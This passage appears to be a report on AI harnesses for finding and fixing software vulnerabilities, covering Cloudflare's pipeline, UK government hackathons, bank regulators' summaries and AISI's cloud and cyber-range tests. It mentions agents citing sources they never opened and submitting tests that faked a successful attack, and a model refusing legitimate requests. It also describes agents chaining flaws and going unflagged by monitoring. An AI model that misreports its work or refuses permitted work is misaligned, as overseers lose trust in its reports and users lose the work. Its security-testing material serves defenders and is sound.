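Adding reviewers does not necessarily help. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a 31-day search in which agents tried to disprove about 171 suspected flaws in seven projects and rejected about 79% of them. Early in the search, more than 80 agents worked on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Ten of them reviewed a supposed flaw that would have let an attacker recover encrypted data by sending altered messages and comparing the program's responses, and all ten endorsed it. A fresh agent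 then compiled the library, ran three cases and found that the responses that should have differed were identical, which showed that the flaw did not exist.

Reviewers can also all reject a real flaw. Agarwal's agents unanimously dismissed an overflow in a colour-management library on the grounds that an attacker would need to deliver a 174-megabyte file. Another agent, told to look for a better trigger, found a 4.8-kilobyte one, and the flaw received a CVE. Counting only a harness's false reports would not reveal such a mistake. Cloudflare's validators reject thousands of claims, so it would be worth having people check a sample of the rejected claims as well as those that pass.

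Cloudflare calls its second model an "unbiased" third party, which overstates its independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Two of the best models may therefore share more mistakes than one would expect, even if they come from different developers.

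A second model can still be useful. In one of Agarwal's projects, a model from another developer found errors in three of 19 fixes that the first family of models had approved. It helped less with false findings, making about five rejections across the whole search, or 3% of the total. Agarwal worked alone and never tested the effect of removing each check individually, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

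Cloudflare's validators once rejected 40% of candidates and now reject 11%, which the company credits to better information from the recon stage. The current rate is far below Agarwal's 79%, partly because a Cloudflare hunter has to supply a working test before validation begins. But a lenient validator would also reject few candidates, so the low rate alone doesn't prove that the candidates are better.

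Cloudflare saw more false positives in projects written in C and C++ than in those written in memory-safe languages such as Rust. Memory errors are plausible almost anywhere in C code, so a model flags many that don't exist, and these become false positives unless a memory checker like Mozilla's filters them out.

### Whether an attacker can reach the flaw

A confirmed flaw in a shared library may affect every program that uses it, or none. Cloudflare's tracing stage starts one agent for each repository that depends on the faulty code. Each agent follows the connections between programs to see whether outside input could reach the flaw. If it could, the system creates new hunting tasks in that repository. Cloudflare considers this the most important stage.

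A connection in the code between a program and a flaw doesn't prove that an attacker can reach the flaw. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) examined a version of the MongoDB database that includes a vulnerable release of Brotli, a compression library. A map of the code shows a possible route from MongoDB to the flaw, but MongoDB's default settings use other compression methods for network messages, so an attacker can't send the harmful input by that route. An administrator could open the route by enabling Brotli, without changing any code.

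Cloudflare's judgment agent searches the company's wiki, tickets, code history and configuration to learn how a service runs in production. It checks whether a reported flaw is still in the latest code and finds the team responsible. It then separates flaws that attackers could exploit now from real flaws they can't currently reach and from reports about the wrong component.

Agents still make many mistakes on a simpler version of this task. *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 75 cases in which a project used a library with a known vulnerability. Security experts had judged that only 22 of the projects (29.3%) were affected. The two best models scored similarly on a combined measure of false warnings and missed cases, but made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 12% of the affected projects, and about a quarter of its warnings were wrong. GPT-5.5 missed 27%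 of the affected projects, but only about 11% of its warnings were wrong. An organisation has to decide which error is worse for it, because a false warning wastes an engineer's time while a missed case may leave a service open to attack.

Models were also worse at explaining why a project was safe than at identifying it as safe. The reason matters because if only a setting blocks the attack, somebody needs to make sure that the setting doesn't change. A configuration change won't usually make the flaw dangerous if the program never calls the faulty function.

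Barsch and colleagues found that agents did better when separate judges checked their work. They tested agents on 54 cases in C and C++ programs, including some in which the library had no known vulnerability. The agents often hedged on those or reported a flaw that didn't exist. On a measure that weights each kind of case equally, agents working alone scored between 0.556 and 0.667. One of them, Qwen 3.8, reached 0.819 when four judges checked its work and it could revise its answer.

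The harness recorded every file the agent opened, every tool it called and every web request it made, and the judges compared the agent's claims with those records. The judges caught agents citing sources they had never opened and submitting tests that imitated a successful attack. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest score when it worked alone, but it was the best judge and agreed with human reviewers on 94% of the claims it checked. Checking a specific claim against a log appears to be much easier than carrying out the whole analysis. These results support Cloudflare's decision to separate the jobs, though they don't show how accurate its own judgment agent is. That agent has more information about production than the agents in either benchmark.

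### Deduplication at scale

Different agents may describe the same flaw in different words or attribute it to different lines of code. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports this problem and the opposite one, where a single report combines several flaws. Its procedure splits combined reports into separate claims, then groups the claims that one fix would resolve.

Crashes are somewhat easier to compare. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes a finalist system in the AI Cyber Challenge that first compares where the program crashed. If the locations differ, three models compare the crash reports, and a majority decides whether they are duplicates. Cloudflare can't use crash locations for logic flaws such as a missing permission check, because these flaws don't crash the program.

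Cloudflare also can't ask a model to compare every pair of findings. A set of *n* findings has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the 13,841 findings in Cloudflare's validation system would need about 96 million comparisons. Doubling the number of findings would roughly quadruple the number of comparisons.

Ordinary code therefore makes a shortlist first. It indexes the files, functions, security boundaries and unusual words in each finding, so a new finding that mentions a rarely used function will match only a few others. An agent then reads those and decides whether one fix would close them all. If each shortlist had ten entries, the agent would make about 138,000 comparisons instead of 96 million. The shortlist can miss a duplicate, however, if two reports of the same flaw have no file, function or unusual word in common.

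Merging duplicate records saves engineers from fixing the same bug twice, but a wrong merge can hide a real bug, as happened in the AI Cyber Challenge. Cloudflare reduces this risk by asking whether one fix would resolve both findings, as well as comparing their locations. It also gives each flaw a permanent identifier, so finding it again reopens the old record.

### Drafting and reviewing fixes

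The fixing agent rewrites the hunter's draft patch in the repository's usual style. It runs the test for the flaw before and after the change, and the test should fail the first time and pass the second. If the test still fails after the change, or a wider test run shows that something else has broken, the system blocks the change and alerts a person. Successful patches also go to a human reviewer, because the agent cannot merge code itself.

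Cloudflare became careful about letting a model write its own patches after a few went out that fixed the original bug but broke something other code depended on. The system often runs only the test for the flaw being fixed, and that test can't catch every such side effect. It runs the full test suite when it can't run the relevant test separately.

Cloudflare gives example timings for a repository of about 30,000 lines. The search takes three or four hours and produces about 100 findings. Another three hours of sorting reduces them to 80 distinct bugs. Drafting fixes at five minutes each takes almost seven hours, so the automated work takes about 14 hours in total. The ten or so most serious bugs then take five days to review and fix in production, and the rest take 15 to 20 days. Even at a company with its own harness, human work and careful releases account for most of the delay.

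### From 20,799 candidates to 7,245 findings

Cloudflare's June figures cover the lifetime of the system up to that point.

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the discovery system | 20,799 |
| Candidates that survived validation | 12,057 |
| Findings added from other automated sources | 1,784 |
| Total in the validation system | 13,841 |
| Duplicates | −5,442 |
| Wrong repository, low risk or not a risk | −1,154 |
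| Findings for engineering teams | 7,245 |

About 58% of the original candidates survived validation. The other 42% included duplicates, findings that someone still had to reproduce by hand and bugs that Cloudflare sent elsewhere, as well as false findings. Duplicates then made up 39% of the combined pool, even though the discovery system had already removed some. An organisation that counted findings before removing these duplicates would greatly overestimate the number of bugs in its code.

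Cloudflare says that the process reduces the number of candidates by roughly 65%, which matches the fall from 20,799 to 7,245. But the final figure also includes findings from the other sources, which supplied 1,784 in total. The share of the discovery system's own candidates that survived is therefore between 26% (5,461 candidates, if all 1,784 of the other findings survived) and 35% (if none did).

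The 7,245 findings also vary in importance. Some describe flaws that an attacker could exploit from the internet, while others describe configuration errors or risky dependencies. Cloudflare calls the findings actionable because they passed its automated checks. It does not report how many its engineers later accepted, rejected or fixed, so there is no false-report rate to compare with Mozilla's.

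Anthropic had reported on 22 May that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical in severity. Cloudflare's team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but neither company gave the rate. The increase to 7,245 in less than a month doesn't show that the harness became more productive, because the June pool covers 145 repositories and includes findings from other sources, whereas Cloudflare's May post mentions just over fifty repositories. The two totals may also use different definitions of a bug.

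### Why there is no figure for missed bugs

Cloudflare doesn't claim a figure for recall, the share of all real flaws that a search finds, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in its code. Organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge could measure recall for the flaws they had planted.

The earlier result that one run of the skill found about half of what repeated runs found doesn't measure recall either, because it only compares runs of the same method. Suppose two runs each find 50 bugs, with 25 in common. If all bugs were equally easy to find, this overlap would suggest a total of about 100. But both runs are likely to find the easy bugs and miss the difficult ones, so the true total could be much higher.

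Cloudflare uses indirect measures instead. It divides each repository into combinations of code area and attack class, then repeats the gapfill stage until it stops producing findings. When engineers change a prompt, they try it on a repository they have set aside and see whether it covers more combinations. These checks can reveal neglected areas, but not a kind of flaw that the model consistently fails to recognise. Cloudflare's repeated scans keep finding new bugs, which is clear evidence that earlier scans missed some.

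### Other models in the same harness

Cloudflare also ran other leading models through the harness it used for Mythos Preview. These models found what Cloudflare called a "fair number" of the same bugs, and some reasoned better than its engineers had expected. But they usually stopped before building an attack chain, explaining why a bug was interesting and important but leaving open whether an attacker could exploit it. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into a working proof of a more serious attack, though it sometimes refused legitimate requests to do so.

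Cloudflare's comparison is more informative than Mozilla's comparison of two searches, because the models used the same harness. But Cloudflare doesn't name the other models or say how many bugs each found, and it decided against a formal benchmark. Its account supports the view that other models can find many of the same flaws with a good harness, though it doesn't show how many they would miss.

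The difference in ability to build attack chains matters most when a team can't fix everything. A team that fixes every confirmed bug will close the individual weaknesses even if no model connects them. But most teams have a backlog, and minor bugs can stay in it for years. A working chain gives the team a reason to fix some of those bugs first.

By June Cloudflare no longer regarded any one model as essential. Different models found different bugs in the same code, so the company designed the harness to let engineers replace models easily. This also protects Cloudflare if a provider withdraws a model or changes how it behaves. Running several models on the same code should improve coverage, though each additional search adds cost and produces more duplicates to remove.

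The commercial service that Cloudflare introduced in September uses OpenAI models. According to Sanderson and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Cyber takes part in recon, hunting and validation, so the service relies less on the separation between models that Cloudflare had recommended in June. Cloudflare staff check the results before customers see them. The service also uses traffic data to rank findings, giving more weight to a flaw in a busy part of a website or one that attackers have recently probed. Customers decide whether to apply a code patch. With their advance permission, Cloudflare can also deploy a narrow firewall rule that blocks requests to the vulnerable code while the customer's engineers review the fix.

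## UK government departments and banks: scanning code and acting on the findings

In 2026 the British government gave nine public organisations access to AI models and let their teams build their own tools, unlike Cloudflare, which built one pipeline for all its code. The teams met in person every week for a month to scan public government repositories for unknown vulnerabilities. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) organised the work. It is a partnership between the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security. Specialists from the NCSC and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the teams.

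According to *When AI Leaves the Lab*, by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), these hackathons produced 407 findings and used £13,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that model companies charge for. GC3 wanted evidence from real code because a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model can help find and fix real vulnerabilities.

Starting with public code avoided a lot of paperwork. The government encourages departments to publish new source code unless they have a specific reason not to, so attackers could already read these repositories. Departments had checked the code before publishing it, so they could send it to a model company with little further review.

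### Three designs

One team sent each repository through six AI agents in sequence: triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Each agent read and challenged the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism existed. A team member then checked every line, confirmed that the weakness was exposed and dealt with the false positives.

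GC3 doesn't mention any agent in this chain that ran the code. Agents that only read code can all accept the same plausible mistake, as ten did in Agarwal's search of OpenSSL, so the person at the end of the chain was important for catching such mistakes.

Another team started with conventional scanners:

1. Gitleaks looked for passwords and keys left in the code, Trivy for components with known flaws, Semgrep for risky patterns, and Hadolint for mistakes in the files that describe how to package software. The results went into one ranked document.
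2. A model treated the scanners' warnings as leads. It read the source code with the help of OWASP and CWE, two public frameworks that describe common weaknesses.
3. Subagents each took one possible attack chain and investigated whether an attacker could combine several findings.
4. A final model stage checked whether each finding was viable.

Cloudflare's agents could call Semgrep but never did. This harness ran the scanners first, so the model always received their results. Scanners are cheap to run and give consistent results, but they are best at recognising known patterns. The export page in the expenses service was missing a permission check, and a scanner might flag nothing there. The model could still find the omission by reading the source code, as long as it didn't examine only the code that the scanners had flagged.

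A department with hundreds of services turned an organisation-wide audit into five Claude Skills, each covering a particular domain. Skills are sets of written instructions, like Cloudflare's first harness. Different people could then run the same checks on every repository and get more consistent work from the model. A skill for the expenses service could include the rule on who may see a claim. But instructions drawn from an old audit tend to direct the model towards problems the auditors already understood, and someone has to update them when the services change.

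GC3 doesn't give separate results for the three designs. The organisers also reviewed what worked each week and built on the best approaches, which was sensible for finding vulnerabilities but makes it harder to tell how much each design contributed. An organisation could combine all three designs by running scanners first, giving the model written rules about the organisation's services, and having other agents challenge the findings.

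### What the £13,000 bought

The tokens cost about £32 per finding, or £1,400 per organisation. These figures exclude the cost of repairs and the time people spent attending the hackathons, building the tools and checking the results. If checking each finding had taken two hours at £50 an hour, for example, the checking alone would have cost £40,700, about three times as much as the tokens.

Departments already knew about some of the 407 findings and had compensating controls, which are other protections that make a weakness harder to exploit. GC3 doesn't say how severe the findings were, how many were new or how many repositories the teams scanned. It also doesn't say how many candidates the reviewers rejected, so the false-report rate is unknown.

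It is also unclear how many of the flaws departments fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reports that the government found and patched hundreds. GC3 says only that departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and prioritised critical and high-risk issues that they judged exploitable. It found no evidence that attackers had used any of the weaknesses.

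One critical flaw was in old automation for a repository that supports an important digital service. An outsider could have made the automation run code of their choosing, and might then have stolen credentials and altered the repository. A scan of only the service's code could have missed the flaw, because it was in the tooling used to build and release the service. The repository was public, so an attacker with similar tools could also have found the flaw.

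Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June that the government was finding vulnerabilities that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*). That is plausible, especially for flaws that involve several services, because GC3 found that the models could trace vulnerabilities across service boundaries and connect technical details with the software's purpose. But the hackathons had no separate group of human testers examine the same code, so they don't show how much time the models saved.

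### Does architecture matter more than the model?

GC3 concluded that architecture matters most, and that the model matters less than how people use it. The best results came from giving models narrow tasks within a structured pipeline. GC3 says that many frontier and near-frontier models perform comparably at scanning code when the pipeline is suitable. It cites research by the AI Security Institute and says the hackathons supported this finding.

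The hackathons are weak evidence for this because GC3 doesn't report testing two models in the same harness, or one model in two harnesses, on the same repository. The AI Security Institute's research agrees with GC3's conclusion, but the institute helped with the hackathons, so its research is not independent confirmation.

The model matters too, and GC3 credits Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 with a "step-change in cyber capabilities". This is compatible with its conclusion if a model has to be good enough to use the tools, but improving it beyond that level helps less than improving the harness. The Naptime results fit this explanation, since GPT-3.5 Turbo gained little from good tools.

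GC3's claim is also limited to scanning code. Models that perform similarly on that task may differ greatly in how well they build attack chains, and Cloudflare saw that ability as Mythos Preview's main advantage. To test the claim properly, researchers need to run several models in several harnesses on the same code, as one controlled comparison does with 24 combinations.

### The second pilot and Project Dromos

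GC3 planned a second phase with more departments, more models and closed code, which the government does not publish. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that two pilots had helped to identify and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. On 1 December The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) put the number at 1,300, across 18 departments.

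*AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reports a total of 1,352 findings in 548 repositories, or about 2.5 per repository, and gives the programme's name as Project Dromos. If the total includes the 407 findings from the hackathons, the second pilot produced 945. The government has not published a breakdown by severity or department. The published totals also do not separate closed code from public code, so they don't show whether the methods from the hackathons worked as well on private systems.

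It is also unclear whether all the vulnerabilities were fixed. The Cabinet Office writes of identifying and fixing over a thousand potential vulnerabilities, but the assurance Chapman reports covers only the critical ones. One December finding could have let an outsider run malicious code on an unnamed government service. This is probably the automation flaw GC3 described in June, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence of what the second pilot found.

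In November, *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026) reported that a researcher had found more than 100 serious flaws in government code. If the pilots had already scanned that code, they had missed many flaws or left many unfixed. If they hadn't, the 548 repositories left out some code that badly needed attention.

Some experts argue that occasional scans like these can't keep up with attackers who search all the time, according to Sina's *英国政府用AI对计算机系统进行安全测试，揪出1300多个安全漏洞* (2026), a Chinese summary of The i Paper's story. The objection is reasonable, because developers can introduce a flaw the day after a scan. Running smaller harnesses on each code change, as Cloudflare advises, would help with flaws in new code but not with those the original scan missed. The government has allocated another £24 million to extend the programme to more systems and services.

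### What banks add to the problem

Financial firms have been trying these models on systems whose code outsiders can't read. In September 2026, two British authorities published summaries of what firms had told them. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026) covers themes from a forum where firms share information about advanced models. The summary from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, covers its own discussions with firms.

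The two authorities say that neither paper gives guidance or sets new regulatory expectations. They don't name the firms or say how many findings were true, so the papers are more useful as a list of problems to plan for than as evidence of how well any harness works.

Firms told the FCA that the value they got from AI depended less on the model than on the harness. The FCA uses "harness" more broadly than GC3 does, to include governance, human oversight and the firm's operating environment, so these reports don't necessarily support GC3's conclusion. For example, a bank with a year's worth of repairs waiting would gain little from a model that finds twice as many flaws. Its staff could truthfully say that the model mattered less than everything around it, without having learned which model finds more flaws. The Bank of England says only that the benefits may depend as much on the harness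 as on the model.

### Which repositories and data a model may see

A harness usually works better when the model has more information about the organisation. Source code, lists of systems, security architecture and details of existing controls can help the model judge whether a flaw matters, but they would also help an attacker. According to the Bank of England, a central question of risk management is what information a model and its harness can safely receive.

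Some firms may keep certain repositories, sensitive intellectual property or higher-risk parts of the business out of the harness. This protects the information, but it can exclude the systems an attacker would most like to reach. A bank that withholds its payment code can't treat a clean scan of everything else as evidence that payments are safe. It could have people review that code, or run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, if the model is good enough.

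Withholding context can also lead to false reports about code that the model is allowed to read. But a firm can tell the model who may see an expense claim without giving it any actual claims. Firms can often separate the two by deciding individually whether the model may see code, documents, settings and customer data.

Supplier assurance means checking that an outside company can be trusted with such material. A bank might ask how long a supplier keeps the bank's code, which employees can read it and whether the supplier trains models on it. The bank also needs to know which other companies are involved. The Bank of England notes that some commercial scanning systems are hard to inspect and may use several models. A product could therefore send code to a model company other than the one the bank has approved.

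The harness also needs protection because it may hold source code, test accounts and a list of unfixed flaws. The Bank of England includes misuse of a compromised model or harness among the risks to consider.

### Keeping tests away from production

Firms generally consider it riskier to put a model directly into a production network, particularly if someone has removed its cyber safeguards or it can interact with live systems. They are exploring isolated environments instead, including ones that closely resemble production. The Bank of England suggests separating several kinds of access and testing, which would have different uses and risks for the expenses service:

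| Access or test | What the bank could learn | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The export page has no permission check | The code leaks |
| Production-like test environment | Ben can export Ana's claim | The test copy contains real employees' records |
| Test from outside the network | Whether someone on the internet can reach the export page | Too many requests slow the live service |
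| Production network | Whether the live settings block the export | The agent changes real claims or reaches another system |
| Attack simulation by people | Whether security staff notice the export | A tester goes beyond the agreed scope |

Source code should have its own row because firms may treat it as a production asset even when the scan does not connect to a production network. Permission to read the code should not include permission to connect to the service. The AI Security Institute has gone beyond scanning code by letting agents test its own cloud.

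A more realistic test environment is more likely to contain sensitive data or connections to real systems. The Bank of England says the right balance depends on the use, the quality of the controls and how confident the firm is in human oversight.

Firms can build many of the rules into the harness and its environment. They can limit who may start a test and for what purpose, isolate the network, monitor the agents and require approval before certain actions. In the expenses example, the harness could let the agent request an export between two made-up accounts without asking anyone, but make it wait for a named person's approval before running a test from outside the network. Firms told the FCA that they limited the model's permissions and required human approval for higher-risk actions. Approving every request would be slow, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests may stop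 reading them carefully.

### Replacing models and tools

Firms can buy a harness, use open-source components or write their own. The Bank of England reports that no single approach seems complete yet. A model company's own harness may suit its model well but may give the customer less control over context and checking. Internal and open-source tools can be easier to adapt, but the firm needs engineers to maintain and document them.

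An orchestration layer can connect several harnesses and send each job to the one that suits it. A bank might use one product to look for flaws, another to validate them, and its ordinary ticketing system to assign repairs. If the bank keeps the results in a common format, it can replace one product without rebuilding the rest, or run two products on the same repository to see which finds more real flaws.

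This flexibility adds work, because the bank has to check each additional supplier before sending it code, and different tools will report the same flaw in different ways. A bank that can spare only two engineers may do better with one harness that they understand. The orchestration layer is most useful when a bank has enough people to compare tools and the authority to move its code between them.

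### Owners for findings and time for repairs

Firms told the FCA that AI is finding vulnerabilities faster than they can respond. Even after experts reject a substantial share of the reports, there may be more genuine flaws than engineers can handle. Suppose a bank's harness produces 300 reports a month, and reviewers confirm 100. If the bank can test and deploy only 40 fixes a month, it will have 360 unfixed flaws after six months. Reducing false reports would save the reviewers time but wouldn't shrink the backlog.

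Every finding needs an owner who can get it fixed or accept the risk of leaving it. This can be hard to arrange when one team wrote the code, another runs the service and a third manages the shared library that contains the flaw. Some firms have looked for such problems by starting with small, targeted uses of AI. They learned where checking slowed down, how ownership of repairs worked in practice and whether their procedures for changing software could handle more findings.

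A small trial can therefore be worthwhile even if it finds few vulnerabilities. GC3 learned much the same from its hackathons, where agents produced candidate vulnerabilities far faster than people could check them. Poorly scoped runs also used tokens on low-value targets.

Severity ratings are not enough for deciding what to fix first, because each rating covers only a single flaw. Firms told the FCA that they increasingly consider how much disruption a whole attack chain could cause. The FCA suggests considering whether an attacker can reach and exploit the flaw, what other protections exist, and which business services depend on the system. For example, a moderate flaw that completes a route to the payment system could need fixing before a high-rated flaw in a test server that nobody uses.

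A rushed patch to a bank's payment system may itself stop customers from paying their bills, so the FCA asks firms whether they can fix urgent problems quickly while controlling the risk of the changes. Firms need enough capacity to test patches, make emergency changes and gather evidence that the fix has closed the flaw. A model that drafts patches will help with only part of this work, because faster drafting will lengthen the testing queue if the testing team is already busy.

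Banks often can't fix a flaw themselves because it is in a supplier's product. Some firms have begun asking suppliers whether they use AI to find vulnerabilities, how they check the results, when they tell customers and how quickly they can issue fixes. The Bank of England warns that smaller suppliers may have fewer engineers for the extra work. Until a fix arrives, a bank may have to restrict access to the product or turn off a feature, and it can't do either promptly unless it knows where it uses the product.

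### The NCSC's questions

The NCSC recommends that organisations ask ten questions before they use AI to find vulnerabilities. Cyber Tzar's *10 questions to ask when using AI models to find vulnerabilities* (2026) dates the list to 11 May. The agency recognised that organisations might feel pressure to try the new models, and urged them to consider the security, legal, operational and staffing risks first, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. Its questions include:

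- What does the organisation hope to achieve?
- Is AI the best way to improve its security?
- Does it have a process for managing the vulnerabilities that AI finds?

Vocolife's *NCSC* summarises the agency's warning that finding vulnerabilities does not improve security by itself and could make it worse. For example, a company might move engineers from patching known flaws to investigating hundreds of doubtful reports. An attacker could also steal the resulting list of weaknesses.

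The NCSC was no less concerned about the threat in December, when its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) described the progress of frontier models as changing the risks for all organisations. But the question it raised in May, whether AI is the best way to improve security, is still a good one for a company that doesn't know what software it runs. Basic security and an accurate inventory will often help such a company more than a scan for unknown flaws. It will need the inventory anyway to work out which services a new finding affects and who has to fix them.

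## UK AI Security Institute: agents in its own cloud and in simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had helped government departments scan their code, also let models attack its own systems. Its engineering, security and cyber teams spent two weeks looking for misconfigurations in the cloud platform its researchers use. A misconfiguration is a mistake in a system's setup, such as letting one user's account open another user's storage. It can leave a service open to attack even when its code is correct.

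AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, describes the exercise. The teams worked on a staging copy that was independent of production, but their findings applied equally to both.

### An attacker who is already inside

AISI assumed that the attacker could already run commands on a developer's virtual machine, with the permissions of an ordinary researcher. An outsider might get this access by stealing a login, and a dishonest employee would already have it. The attacker aimed to gain permissions that a researcher should not have, reach other researchers' data and steal credentials. In the expenses service, the equivalent would be giving an agent Ana's account and asking it to reach everyone else's claims.

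Starting a test inside lets a team spend its whole budget on what an intruder could do after getting in, but the test can't measure how hard it would be to get in.

The teams tried three methods, each of which took more human time to start than the one before:

| Method | Setup | Noise | Human time once it was running | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial coding agent read a private code repository | Very little | High | The most, from the most experienced engineers | The largest number of reports rated high or critical, many of them overstated |
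| An autonomous agent probed the staging copy | Engineers had to build the agent and its task | Lower | Mainly checking what the agent had reached | A serious flaw in how the platform separated its users |
| A security researcher directed a commercial coding agent | A researcher had to be present throughout | Lower | Approving every action and following the best leads by hand | The same flaw |

AISI doesn't give the number of reports or hours for each method, or say whether the people using one method knew what the others had found. The table therefore summarises the teams' experience, and a controlled comparison might rank the methods differently.

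### Why the easiest method took the most expert time

The coding agent needed only a repository and a request to act as a security reviewer. It rated the severity of each problem itself. An engineer who knew the codebase reviewed the reports and found that many of the problems were less serious than the agent had rated them, or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were compromises that AISI had made deliberately. In other cases, another part of the codebase already dealt with the problem, and the agent hadn't checked there.

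A junior engineer would have had trouble rejecting these reports, because the reasons to reject them were often in the platform's history or in distant files. If an agent produces 60 serious-looking reports in an afternoon and a senior engineer needs 40 minutes to check each one, the checking takes 40 hours. A team that spends three days building a live test may need less of that engineer's time overall, and can reuse the test.

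This is weak evidence against source-code scanning in general, because AISI used a coding agent with a minimal harness and a second model checked only some of the reports. Automated checks like Cloudflare's should remove many of the reports that took up AISI's engineers' time. An organisation that doesn't build such checks into its harness leaves that work to its staff.

The live agent's task was much easier to check. It had to reach information that an ordinary researcher should not be able to read. If it returned another researcher's data, the access controls had failed, regardless of how well the agent explained what it had done. Mozilla's memory checker makes browser crashes similarly easy to verify.

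AISI built this agent as an evaluation in Inspect, its open-source framework for testing language models. AISI released Inspect in 2024 with features for writing prompts, giving models tools, running multi-turn conversations and having models grade the results. A team that writes an attack as an evaluation has to decide in advance what the agent should try to do and what counts as success. The team can then repeat the task with another model or after fixing a weakness. AISI plans to repeat the cloud exercise as models change.

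In the third method, the researcher read and approved each action before the coding agent ran it. The researcher pursued promising leads while the agent continued to map the environment. Approving each action gives close control over what the agent touches, and an expert can abandon a hopeless lead early. But one researcher can supervise only a limited number of agents, and none of them can continue overnight unless someone is there to approve their actions.

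### A chain of five steps

Both live methods found the same flaw in how the platform isolated its users from one another. An ordinary user could gain extra privileges, move to other users' workloads and read their data, without the victims clicking on anything or making a mistake. The attack needed five independent steps. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the flaw.

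One model found the attack for less than £150 in tokens, and AISI spent less than £1,000 on tokens for the whole project. Staff time would have cost far more, since three teams took part over two weeks.

An agent needs reliability as well as skill to complete a long chain of steps. If it succeeded at each step 80% of the time and could not retry, it would complete a five-step chain in about a third of its attempts (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 95% per step, it would complete the chain in about 77%. Real agents can retry, so these figures are only illustrative, but this compounding helps explain how a moderately better model can suddenly start completing attacks that earlier models never finished.

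Defenders could have broken this chain by fixing any one of the five weaknesses. The other four might still be useful in a different attack, so a team that stops after the first fix is relying on nobody finding another way to combine them.

AISI ran the exercise with several models but doesn't name them. All of them found something worth patching, and the most capable ones combined several flaws to reach data they had no permission to read. Cloudflare had seen a similar difference between Mythos Preview and other models. AISI concludes that defenders are likely to learn something valuable from any recent model. That seems right for individual weaknesses, though an organisation using a weaker model could fix everything the model reported and still leave a route like this one open.

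### What the monitoring noticed

The staging copy had the same defences and detection systems as production, so the exercise also tested whether AISI would notice an intruder of this kind. A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event.

A more advanced system, which combines scans of the cloud environment with small sensors on individual machines, did better. It flagged some of the agent's more aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to assume credentials (act under another identity) and unexpected traffic from the staging environment.

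AISI doesn't say which of the five steps caused an alert, or how quickly a person would have acted on one. Repeated failed attempts are also a sign that an agent is still looking for a route. An attacker who already knew the route could avoid most of these failures and might attract less attention.

An organisation can get a more precise answer from its own tests with little extra work, because the harness should already record when the agent took each action. Security staff can compare that record with their alerts to see which actions would have gone unnoticed, so even a failed attack can reveal a gap in monitoring.

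### How a cyber range measures an agent

AISI's cloud exercise tested one organisation's platform. To compare models, the institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to measure attack or defence skill. Its earlier tests relied more on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a solver breaks into a small system to find hidden text. In the February 2025 talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that these challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represented defensive monitoring poorly. A range can have several operating systems, a realistic network layout and defensive tools. The agent has to explore the range, use one weakness to reach the next and recover when an attempt fails.

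A score depends on the range's rules as well as on the model. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) give the main settings for Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far:

| Setting | In Zero Energy | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems | Stealing one document unnoticed would test different skills |
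| Starting access | A machine connected to the network, but no login for the company's systems | An agent starting outside would also have to break in |
| Tools | A Linux system made for security testing, without internet access | An agent with fewer tools would have to build more of its own |
| Token use | 73.1 million in GPT-6.2 Astra's median run | A low limit would have stopped the agent before it finished |
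| Number of runs | 12 for each of the two Astra models | One success could be luck |

### Zero Energy

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The Decoder reports that the attack has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours. AISI had deliberately left a route through the network. A newer version of Mythos Preview then became the first model to complete both ranges AISI was using at the time, so the institute needed harder ones.

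Zero Energy has no planted attack route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a test of whether models can find and exploit their own way through a network whose designers modelled the threats and had the security design reviewed. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and the NCSC helped review it. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research and has separate Windows environments for its corporate, management and research systems. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and attack-detection software on each machine.

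The institute spent five months on the range and expected it to remain difficult for some time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, because an unrelated fault ended its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July, failed every time.

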